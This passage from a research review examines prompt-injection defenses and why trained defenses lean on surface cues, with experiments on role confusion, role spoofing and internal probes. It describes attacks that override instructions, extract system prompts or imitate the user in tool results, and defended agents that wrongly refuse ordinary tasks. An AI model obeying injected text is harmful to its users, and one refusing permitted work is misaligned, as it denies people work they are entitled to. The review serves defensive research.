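The difference between whether a weakness exists and whether anyone can find it matters in Go as well. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is computationally out of reach, but that these could have been very hard to find. Much of cryptography is secure in practice only because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Current defenses against prompt injection are far from that secure, since attackers often beat them with a few hundred queries, but the theorem doesn't rule out a future defense that would take too much computation to break.

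Another argument is that whether a sentence is an instruction depends on what the user meant, which no fixed boundary in the text can settle. The assistant can't summarize the supplier's email without letting it affect the output, and sometimes the user wants the assistant to do what the email asks. This is a good argument against expecting perfection, because some requests are ambiguous. It is weak in the original example, where the user asked only for a summary. The email should affect what the summary says but not which tools the assistant uses, and ordinary software can enforce that distinction.

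### Restricting what the agent can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that enforces the distinction by dividing the work between two models. One receives the user's request but not the email, and writes a short program for the task. The other extracts information from the email but can't call any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. When the user asks for a summary, the program contains no step that sends mail, and nothing in the supplier's email can add one.

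FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The labels follow the data through the agent's work. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the call if, for example, untrusted text has influenced a sensitive action. FIDES can also keep untrusted text in a variable that the planning model passes along without reading.

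These designs, like withholding permission to send mail, can keep the inbox safe whatever the model has learned. Neither Ruth nor Sam could leak the customer files from a room with no way to send anything out. The probability that the inbox stays safe is the same under $N$ and $S$, so observing that it stayed safe doesn't change the odds.

The model's behavior inside the restrictions could still be informative. If the program expected a delivery date and the model reading the email instead returned a request to forward the inbox, researchers could see from a log that the injection had worked on the model although the attack had failed. The supplier's email could also make that model write a false summary, which CaMeL would pass on to the user because the program allows the model to write summaries.

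## Evidence that trained defenses rely on surface cues

Several teams have tested what a trained defense relies on by changing one feature of the model's input, such as an instruction's position or role label, and keeping everything else the same. Some of these tests use attacks and others use harmless text. The evidence that models rely on position is fairly strong, while the evidence that they rely on wording and topic is weaker.

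### Moving one instruction between roles

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues compare two hypotheses about defended models. Under Hypothesis A, the model learns to tell roles apart and responds accordingly. Under Hypothesis B, it learns to respond in certain ways to certain patterns, regardless of which role they appear in.

To test these, the team wrote 50 cases in ten fields, including finance, law and healthcare. In each case, the system prompt told the model to decline one kind of request, and the user then made one. For example, a financial assistant was told not to recommend particular investments, and the user asked whether to put $10,000 into Tesla or cryptocurrency. In one version, the user's message also included a sentence telling the model to disregard its constraints. In the other, that sentence came at the end of the system prompt, where it had as much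 authority as the constraints.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and sampled ten responses to each prompt. The table shows how often each model still declined the request.

| Model | Override in the user's message | Override in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Whoever writes the constraints can also lift them, so an override in the system prompt should have worked. The original model accepted it there about a quarter of the time, so it gave some weight to the message's role, but the fine-tuned model almost never accepted it. A benchmark that placed overrides only in user messages would not have shown this change.

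The source rule predicts a large difference between the two columns, so the result counts against it. The danger rule also fits poorly, since a question about Tesla shares isn't very dangerous. The resemblance rule fits well, because the override sounds like an attack in either place. But the constraints came before the override in both versions, so a model that follows whichever instruction comes first would behave the same way. So would a model that had become more likely to refuse.

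The test's system prompt forbids something and then lifts the ban, which looks like a mistake, so a careful model might reasonably keep to the ban. This could explain some of the refusals, but not why fine-tuning made them much more common.

Models without special defense training also have trouble with roles. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested general-purpose models on contradictory demands, such as conflicting requirements for the language or length of a reply. When one demand was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the models did not reliably prioritize the system prompt.

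### Two shortcuts in learning roles

Wang's team then trained models without showing them any attacks, so that they couldn't pass a security test by recognizing familiar ones. The team trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on about 2,300 examples. The system prompt set a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. One system prompt asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user asked what would happen if humans could live forever, and the correct reply was "Hypothetical". The user has no authority in this setup, so the user's messages are equivalent to the supplier's email in the mail assistant example.

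The test attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to make a model reveal a secret or grant them access. Training helped a lot, but in one remaining failure, the model carried out a user message's request for a grammar check instead of checking for a password. Grammar checks resembled the tasks in the training system prompts, so the team suspected that the model was following certain kinds of tasks wherever they appeared. They swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, and the model's replies stayed largely the same.

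To remove this shortcut, the team added swapped examples to the training data so that the kind of task no longer predicted the role. The table shows the share of attacks the model resisted.

| Attacks | Before training | First training set | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the system prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% |
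| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

In the training and test data behind these promising results, every system prompt began with its key instruction, but real system prompts often begin with something else. When the team put harmless general sentences before the key instruction, the model resisted far fewer attacks. Performance fell from 100% to below 50% on a simplified attack that tries to make the model begin its answer with a chosen word. The same sentences did much less damage when they came after the key instruction.

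The meaning of the added sentences might have distracted the model, so the team ran two other tests. They inserted empty filler tokens in one, and in the other they left the text alone and changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Both had the same effect, which grew with the distance from the start. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave special authority to the text nearest the beginning and treated everything after it, including the real instruction and the attack, about equally.

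The first patch left this shortcut in place because several cues had predicted the role. Trusted text differed from untrusted text in its kind of task, its distance from the start, its order and its role markers. Swapping the contents removed only the difference in task, so a model could still get every training example right by using position. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes models very good at marking the first few tokens, whereas role markers are rare in pretraining text. Adding examples with filler before the key instruction also reduced the models' reliance on distance from the start, but the team expects patching shortcuts one by one will always leave others.

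The position experiment matters for security because changing the cue made attacks succeed. The role markers stayed the same while the behavior changed, so these models did not rely on the markers alone. The experiment doesn't show that commercial models use the same shortcut, because the shortcut depended on a small training set in which the key instruction always came first.

### Making the role easier to detect

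Wang's team looked for a remedy that would work against shortcuts nobody had identified yet. If the last token of the system prompt has position number $k$, the first token of the user's message would normally have the number $k+1$. They changed it to

$$k + 1 + d,$$

where $d$ is a fixed gap, and kept the order of tokens within each message. An application can add this gap automatically, and an attacker who controls only the words of the message can't remove it. The team used a gap of 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma 2 9B, another small open model, and trained both on the first training set, without the swapped examples.

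| Attacks resisted | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the system prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also reduced reliance on the start-of-text shortcut in models trained with the swapped examples, and it hardly affected performance on ordinary inputs. Training the role markers more heavily made little difference. This suggests that models rely on surface cues partly because the usual role signals are weak, and that they will rely more on a stronger one.

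With the remedy, attempts to gain access still succeeded 63% of the time against Llama and half the time against Gemma, even though these attacks were not adaptive.

### When a surface cue is enough

Li and colleagues, in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, propose a condition under which a defense will learn cues like these. Let $z$ be a prompt's label in the training data, "benign" or "attack", and let $\phi(x)$ be some surface feature of the prompt $x$, such as the presence of a particular word. The condition is

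$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{semantic intent}(x); z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A; B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A).$$

$H(B)$ is the uncertainty about $B$, in bits, and $H(B \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. The condition is that knowing a surface feature reduces uncertainty about the label much more than knowing the prompt's purpose does.

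Suppose half the training prompts are attacks, so the label has one bit of uncertainty. If every attack ends with a second instruction and no harmless prompt does, this feature provides the full bit of information about the label. If 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts have the feature, it provides about 0.53 bits.

Taken literally, the condition can't hold when the labels are correct. If a prompt counts as an attack because of its purpose, the purpose fully determines the label, and no surface feature can carry more information about the label. But a feature may carry nearly as much and be far easier for a network to detect, which is probably enough for the network to learn it. The formula still helps explain the effect of better training data. If half of the harmless prompts also ended with a second instruction, the feature in the first example would carry only 0.31 bits instead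 of one, and a model that relied on it would make many mistakes in training.

### Two harmless questions in one prompt

Li and colleagues tested whether models rely on position by putting two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and asking for answers to both. They used versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign. The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

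| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4% | 62% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6% | 90% | 5% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the StruQ version of Llama left 66% of second questions unanswered, compared with 8% for the undefended model.

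Li and colleagues count a response as a refusal whenever they can't extract an answer from it, so a model that answers the first question and stops counts as refusing the second. That would be a natural result of StruQ's training, which rewards answering one instruction as though the other weren't there.

The Llama figures are the most striking but are hard to interpret, because the prompt put the first question in the user role and the second in a separate role for input data. A model that had learned to ignore every request in the data role would wrongly skip the second question too, because of its role rather than its position. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same block of instructions, so no role label distinguished them. The two defended versions of Mistral still skipped 62% and 90% of the second questions.

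The comparison with the undefended models is also somewhat uncertain. The paper's main text says that all models received single questions and pairs, but an appendix says the undefended models' figures come from single questions. This doesn't affect the difference between the first and second question within each defended model. Li and colleagues also gave the undefended and StruQ versions of Mistral prompts with five questions each. The undefended model responded at about the same rate throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

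The source rule doesn't explain the Mistral result, because the same principal asked both questions. Neither do the danger and resemblance rules, because exam questions are neither dangerous nor similar to attacks. The position rule does explain it, but so does a habit of answering one question and stopping. Position wasn't the only problem, because the defended Mistral models also got fewer first questions right, about 30% compared with 45.5% for the undefended model.

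### Words that are common in attacks

The earliest of these findings about wording concerned filters. If a programmer asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code, a filter might flag the question because "ignore" is common in attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from 339 harmless prompts that contain such words. To choose these words, they looked for ones that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary text, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove unsuitable ones. The table shows how accurately several filters classified different kinds of text.

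| Filter | Ordinary harmless text | Harmless text with trigger words | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 34.1% | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86.2% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.9% | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| InjecGuard | 85.7% | 87.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard and Deepset also flagged most ordinary text, so trigger words only partly explain their very low scores on NotInject. The result for ProtectAI v2 is better evidence, because that model handled ordinary text well and did much worse when trigger words appeared.

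After first training InjecGuard, their own filter, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word that the filter flagged showed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged words, added them to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and its detection of attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. The filter evidently didn't need to rely so heavily on those words to catch the attacks in the test.

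Li and colleagues looked for the same bias in trained models, using 113 of the NotInject prompts, each with three trigger words. The undefended Llama model called 8 of them prompt injections, compared with 14 for the StruQ version and 18 for SecAlign. The undefended Mistral model flagged 3, the StruQ version 17 and the SecAlign version none. These differences are small and come from a small test. The StruQ version of Mistral also called 11% of ordinary harmless prompts injections, so the trigger words raised its rate by only about four percentage points.

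The paper's headline figure, an increase in false refusals of up to 50%, comes from the filter LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing trigger words. When Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so something else about these prompts must have caused most of the false alarms. Deleting the words barely changed Deepset's rate, which went from 87.6% to 86.7%. ProtectAI v2's rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, again the best evidence for a word-based rule.

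Another weakness of the test is that it had the trained models classify texts as injections or not, but the defenses train them to do a task while ignoring injections. A model's classification of a text may not match how it treats the same text while summarizing an email. The evidence for the resemblance rule is therefore good for some filters but weak for models trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

### Unfamiliar topics

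Li and colleagues also argue that defended models do badly on topics missing from their defense training. They averaged accuracy over MMLU, GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. Llama's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. None of the models solved any AIME problems in the position test.

The topic result is the weakest of the three that Li and colleagues report. To show that unfamiliar topics cause the drop, they would need to compare them with familiar ones, and they acknowledge that they have no explicit split between the two. A general loss of ability would also lower the averages, as would a tendency to give shorter answers, which they also observed. Five of the six averages match those calculated from the position test to within rounding, so the topic result may largely repeat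 the position result.

Estimates of how much these defenses reduce general usefulness vary. *SecAlign* (2024) reported that models trained with StruQ and SecAlign did almost as well as undefended ones on AlpacaEval2, where a judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, object that this measure can hide poor performance, since two equally bad models will have similar win rates against a weak reference. They scored answers against correct ones and reported substantial losses from both defenses. But the released Llama 3 8B versions scored only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than a matched undefended model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The much larger drops that Li and colleagues found probably have more to do with their two-question prompts than with a general loss of knowledge.

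### Agents that abandon legitimate tasks

A mail assistant that refuses to open the inbox can't be hijacked by an email, but it isn't useful. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave defended agents the 97 ordinary user tasks from AgentDojo, with a limit of ten steps per task. They sometimes added attack-like phrases to the tool results but included no real attacks. They also examined the first step separately, when the agent had seen only its system prompt and the user's request.

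| Model | Valid first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The SecAlign models that failed at the first step refused to act. When a user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, the Llama version replied that it couldn't access files, although the system prompt had given it tools to do so. The software prompted it to try again, but it kept refusing until it ran out of steps. The StruQ models mostly produced tool calls that the software couldn't parse.

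These first-step failures happened before the agent had read any outside text, so it can't have mistaken a stranger's command for the user's or reacted to a suspicious phrase in a tool result. A model that followed the source rule and kept its skills would have started the task. But the failures don't point to any particular surface rule. They could come from a learned reluctance to use tools or from damage to the model's ability to use them, and the unreadable calls look more like damage. Li and Zhao also checked whether StruQ had simply wrapped valid calls in extra markup. After removing the markup with software, they found that most of the remaining failures had other causes.

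Li and Zhao argue that early failures lead to loops from which the agent can't recover. This fits the SecAlign version of Mistral, which completed one task out of 97, but not the StruQ version of Llama. The Llama model failed the first step on 77% of tasks but completed 80% of all tasks, so it must have recovered in at least 56 of the 75 tasks where it failed the first step.

The models may also differ from the original defenses. Li and Zhao describe training SecAlign on preferred responses such as a statement that the model can't execute instructions found in a file. In the original method, the preferred response is a plain answer to the user's request. A model trained to prefer refusals is likely to refuse more often, so some of these failures may come from Li and Zhao's training examples.

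Li and Zhao tested Meta SecAlign's released weights directly, and the model did almost as well as the undefended Llama model. In a second run, they put all tool results in the role that Meta SecAlign reserves for untrusted data. The agent completed 89.7% of the tasks without a single refusal or warning, although attack-like phrases appeared in 24.7% of them. Li and Zhao take this as a sign that the role label does not trigger any defensive behavior. But an agent that disregards stray phrases and finishes the user's task is doing what its developers intended. The result is evidence that Meta SecAlign does not follow a strong form of the resemblance rule, under which suspicious phrases would have made it abandon legitimate work.

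### Whether newer models have the same problem

Most of these experiments used models with seven to nine billion parameters, which were already old when the 2026 papers appeared. A more capable model might track the source more easily. Filters have also changed quickly. LakeraGuard wrongly flagged about 12% of the full NotInject set in 2024, but 58.5% of its hardest third in the later study.

OpenAI has found a related shortcut in a newer model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe over-refusal as a common failure when training models on the instruction hierarchy. For example, a model might learn to refuse whenever it sees a password, instead of checking whether it was told to keep the password secret. They therefore included training tasks in which the system prompt gives a password and says it isn't confidential. An attacking model rewrites a harmless request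 to look forbidden, and the trained model fails if it refuses.

GPT-5 Mini scored 0.79 out of 1 on tasks of this kind before the training and 1.00 afterward. On a similar test based on Tensor Trust, which the training did not include, its score went from 0.91 to 0.90. So a production model released in 2025 sometimes refused because of how a request looked, and training removed the problem on the kind of task it covered. Its score on the other test was already high, but the fact that it didn't improve is a reason not to assume the model learned a more general rule.

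### From over-refusal to successful attacks

A model that refuses harmless requests because of some cue doesn't necessarily fall for attacks because of the same cue. It may also consider the instruction's source along with the cue. Suppose the mail assistant scores every instruction and follows those that score above zero. Each instruction starts with 1 point. A tool label subtracts 2 points, wording that resembles an attack subtracts 3, and sounding like the user adds 2.

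A typical injection in the supplier's email scores $1 - 2 - 3 = -4$, so the assistant ignores it. If the user herself writes like an attacker, her request scores $1 - 3 = -2$, and the assistant wrongly ignores it. An attacker who avoids suspicious wording and imitates the user scores $1 - 2 + 2 = 1$, and the assistant obeys. The assistant does use the tool label, since it would obey a plainly worded command from the user but not from the email. Yet it makes both kinds of mistake, and a researcher who had found the cue behind the over-refusals still wouldn't know that the attack worked because it imitated the user.

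To show that a cue explains an attack, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the attack's success changes. Wang's team did this by altering the position numbers. Li and Zhao offer weaker evidence about wording. They report that disguised harmful requests, such as encoded ones, succeeded 81% to 86% of the time against the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama, but only 14% of the time against the undefended model. However, they built this test largely from prompts that undefended models had refused and defended models had accepted, so it was bound to make the defended models look worse. The requests also resemble jailbreaks more than injections hidden in a tool result.

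Results for InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, suggest that removing one cue may not do much against an adaptive attacker. Reducing the filter's tendency to flag trigger words greatly improved its handling of harmless text, but Nasr and colleagues' search still got past it 71% of the time.

PIGuard also still reacts to features that legitimate text shares with attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) tested defenses on 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following some helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Most older benchmarks contain few such instructions, so a defense can do well by treating every outside instruction as an attack. PIGuard and ProtectAI had so much trouble telling helpful instructions from malicious ones that the agents completed almost none of these tasks.

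## Whether models can tell who is speaking

When a mail assistant forwards a user's inbox because of a command in a supplier's email, its actions don't show whether it correctly identified the source of the command. It may have mistaken the command for something the user typed, which is a failure of perception. Or it may have recognized that the command came from a tool result, and so from a stranger, and carried it out anyway, which is a failure of obedience.

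### Behavior when roles conflict

*Control Illusion* tested six models by giving them contradictory instructions under two role labels. The models ranked the roles unreliably and had strong preferences for certain kinds of demand, whichever role they appeared in. According to Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, the same benchmark also attributed the two demands to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern, within the user's message. Models followed the higher-ranking person far more reliably than they followed the system prompt. Deferring to claimed rank is a poor basis for security, because anyone can claim to be a chief executive in an email, but only the developer can write the system prompt.

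A system prompt comes first, has a system label and usually reads like a policy, so a model that ignores it could be responding to any of these features. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated them by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model, collecting almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the earlier one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, the range fell to 23% to 63%. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, every model followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when the same text was in a labeled user message. The role therefore did affect behavior, but in the wrong direction.

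Other models do give the system role extra weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message with a control in which both demands were in the user's message. Moving a demand to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often than in the control. The increase was 20 points for gpt-oss-20b, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the demand 29 points less often. Irrelevant differences between the messages can matter too. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction slightly more often when the two instructions were in different languages.

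None of these results shows whether models fail because they misidentify who is speaking or because they identify the speaker correctly but still follow instructions they shouldn't. Ye and colleagues therefore studied role perception, meaning how the model internally represents where text came from.

### How a role probe works

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers, without changing the model. For a token with activations $h$, the probe computes the probability of each role $r$ as

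$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})},$$

where the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ are learned from examples with known roles. If the probe predicts roles well on new text, then the activations contain information about the role that a weighted sum can extract.

Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would be misleading, because text under a user label usually also sounds like a user. The probe could score well by detecting questions and requests without responding to the label. Ye's team avoided this confound by placing the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), so the probe could learn only how the labels affected the activations.

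The team first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's written reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. When the team removed all the labels, this fell only to 83%, even though the probe had learned from labels alone. When they put the whole conversation under a user label, the probe again gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, and a 2% probability of being user text.

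They then put user messages from 200 real conversations under a tool label, as happens when an injected command imitates a user. The table shows the average probabilities in four models.

| Model | User role, under user label | User role, under tool label | Tool role, under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
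| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

In the middle column, the text still registered as user text at 76% to 88%. Those figures would be close to zero if the label determined how these models represent a text's source. Text that sounds like it comes from a role gets nearly the same internal representation as text that really does, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

### Role confusion and successful attacks

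To see whether role confusion matters for attacks, the team had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarize web pages that contained a command to send out a file of credentials. The command's wording stayed the same, but the surrounding text varied in format and in the source it claimed for the command. The team measured how strongly the command registered as user text and grouped 1,000 trials by the result. Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. The measure still predicted success after the team controlled for the claimed source.

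The paper also introduces an attack that uses text imitating a trusted role. On a set of harmful chat requests, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% after a language model reworded the text to remove the imitation and keep the argument. In gpt-oss-20b, the rewording lowered the probability that the text belonged to the imitated role from 79% to 29%.

Role confusion also helps explain failures that involve no attacker. In gpt-oss-20b, text registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the input, whatever its label. A real system prompt placed 100 tokens in registered at only 5%. This fits the start-of-text shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

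Ye's team then used the probe to predict when the user's instruction would override the system's in 160 conflicts from *Control Illusion*. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen conflict in which the user's instruction prevailed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one in which it did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe scored 0.74, while predicting from prompt length scored 0.59. Role perception therefore explains some of the behavior in these conflicts but leaves much unexplained.

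### Whether resistance is memorized

Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection either by perceiving the injected text's true role or by recognizing a known attack. They conclude that current defenses rely on memorization, because the probes show that models fail to perceive the role correctly.

This argument leaves out other ways a model could resist. A model that follows whichever instruction comes first would ignore many injections without perceiving roles or remembering any attacks. A model might also perceive roles only well enough to resist a plain command, but not a good imitation. The table supports the second possibility, since moving user text under a tool label raised the tool probability in all four models.

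The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. The probes cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, the least resistant of six models in a separate test. In that test, ordinary injections succeeded against it 26% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the other five. Four of those five were closed models that the team couldn't probe, so the claim that their resistance is memorized is based on their behavior.

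A failed probe does not prove that the model has lost the label. The probe was trained on neutral text to divide its probability among a few roles. If style and label both affect the activations it reads, a strong style can dominate the result even when a different probe could recover the label.

Whether a model registers a command as the user's may predict an attack's success without causing it. Text that has this effect may also make the command more prominent or separate it more clearly from the web page, and either could raise the success rate. Rewording an attack has the same problem, since it changes other features of the text along with the imitation.

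Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer models, using 2,000 attacks on each. The probe measured how much the prompt registered as system text, rather than as user text as in Ye's agent trials. It separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, and did worse on unsuccessful attacks, as expected under role confusion. But a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the trusted instruction did better on the successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89. A change in perceived role may be only one of several internal changes that accompany a successful attack.

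### Changing the internal record of the source

A better test of causation would keep the text the same and edit the model's internal record of where the text came from. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studying how a model distinguishes its own messages from other people's. They put identical text in the assistant, user or system role and asked the model who had written it. They then found the few directions in the model's activations along which its own messages differed most from the user's.

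Giving an assistant message the values of a user message along those directions almost stopped the models from claiming they had written it, in all seven setups tested. The reverse edit made them claim user messages more often, but the size of the effect varied widely. Some edits also changed which part a model played in a guessing game that depended on who had written a message, even though the model was never asked about authorship. The model's answers to arithmetic questions stayed accurate. A model's internal record of who wrote a message can therefore affect its behavior.

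The study didn't include the tool role, and injections exploit a different boundary, between the user and other outside sources. Some evidence suggests that models track this boundary less well. In Qwen3.8-27B, the internal difference between the model's own message and a user's lasted through the whole message, while the difference between a user's message and a system message fell by half.

### Newer models and other cues

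More recent models still make this mistake, and style isn't the only cause. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested attacks that imitate both the content of a user's message and the formatting around it. They ran the attacker's tasks from one part of AgentDojo twice, once as a request from the real user and once inside a tool result. The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

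| Model | Request from the user | Imitation in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The first column is a useful control because models refuse some of these tasks even when the user asks. A model following the source rule would score close to zero in the second column. Four of the six models obeyed the imitation about as often as the user, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed it less often. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, but some real tools would filter some of them out.

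In a separate test, the team asked models which role had sent a passage. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but often wrong when the formatting was misleading. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with content. Ye's emphasis on style therefore fits some models better than others.

The application separates messages with special markers that no outside text can contain, so to tell who is speaking, a model needs only to find the latest real marker and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues show that even a two-layer network could do this. But in ordinary training data, a message's content and any text that looks like a marker predict the role almost as well as the real markers do.

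They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of imitation at a time. Each version handled new examples of that kind very well. But training on fake formatting didn't help against misleading content, and training on misleading content helped only slightly against fake formatting. Each version seems to have learned to discount one cue without learning to rely on the true marker.

Asking a model who sent a passage can help tell misperception from disobedience, but an injection can make the answers hard to interpret. At first, the models attributed part of a tool result to the wrong role only when that part was an injection that had fooled them. When the injection also asked the model to give the correct source if questioned, the injection still worked, but the wrong answers mostly disappeared. Either the models then knew the source and obeyed the injection anyway, or their answers no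 longer reflected what they perceived.

### Noticing an attack and acting on it anyway

Other evidence points more clearly to a failure of obedience, in which a model follows an injection even though its hidden states encode the injection's presence. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Across eight models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on unfamiliar attacks and tasks. The probes also detected injections that a search like that of Nasr and colleagues had chosen because they worked, with AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B.

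The team then read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning at 634 points where the team's probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of these cases, the reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 31%, the reasoning didn't discuss the risk. When the team used the probe to trigger a short passage of reasoning about injections before the model's next step, the attack success rate on difficult scenarios fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. For Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 34.6% to zero.

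These results show that a model can detect an attack and still fail to resist it, which Ye's account doesn't predict. But a model could detect something suspicious in its input and still represent the command as the user's. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the signal that an injection was present appeared before the models were trained to use chat roles, so it may reflect how unusual the text is more than who has authority. The added reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because it may have prompted the model to use what it knew about the source, given it new information, or made it generally more cautious.

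When instructions conflict, a probe can also predict which one a model will follow without detecting who gave it. Balp-Straffon's team predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow with 97% accuracy from its activations, compared with 80% from simple features of the prompt. They also raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict by adding a suitable direction to the activations, so the model's usual preference for the user isn't fixed.

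A model may also represent where a message came from without using that information. Of the 25 models in the study by Li, Li and colleagues, 13 had an internal mark that distinguished their own messages, but six of these couldn't recognize the messages when asked. It would be misleading to call such a model mistaken about the source, since it has the information internally, or knowingly disobedient, since its answers don't depend on that information.

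### A false belief or a wrong goal

If prompt injection works mainly because models can't tell who is speaking, that counts against the view that defended models have learned a wrong goal. A model that mistakes the supplier's command for the user's may have the right goal and a false belief, like Ruth with the forged letter. Training it to care more about its user wouldn't help, and might make it carry out the forged command more diligently.

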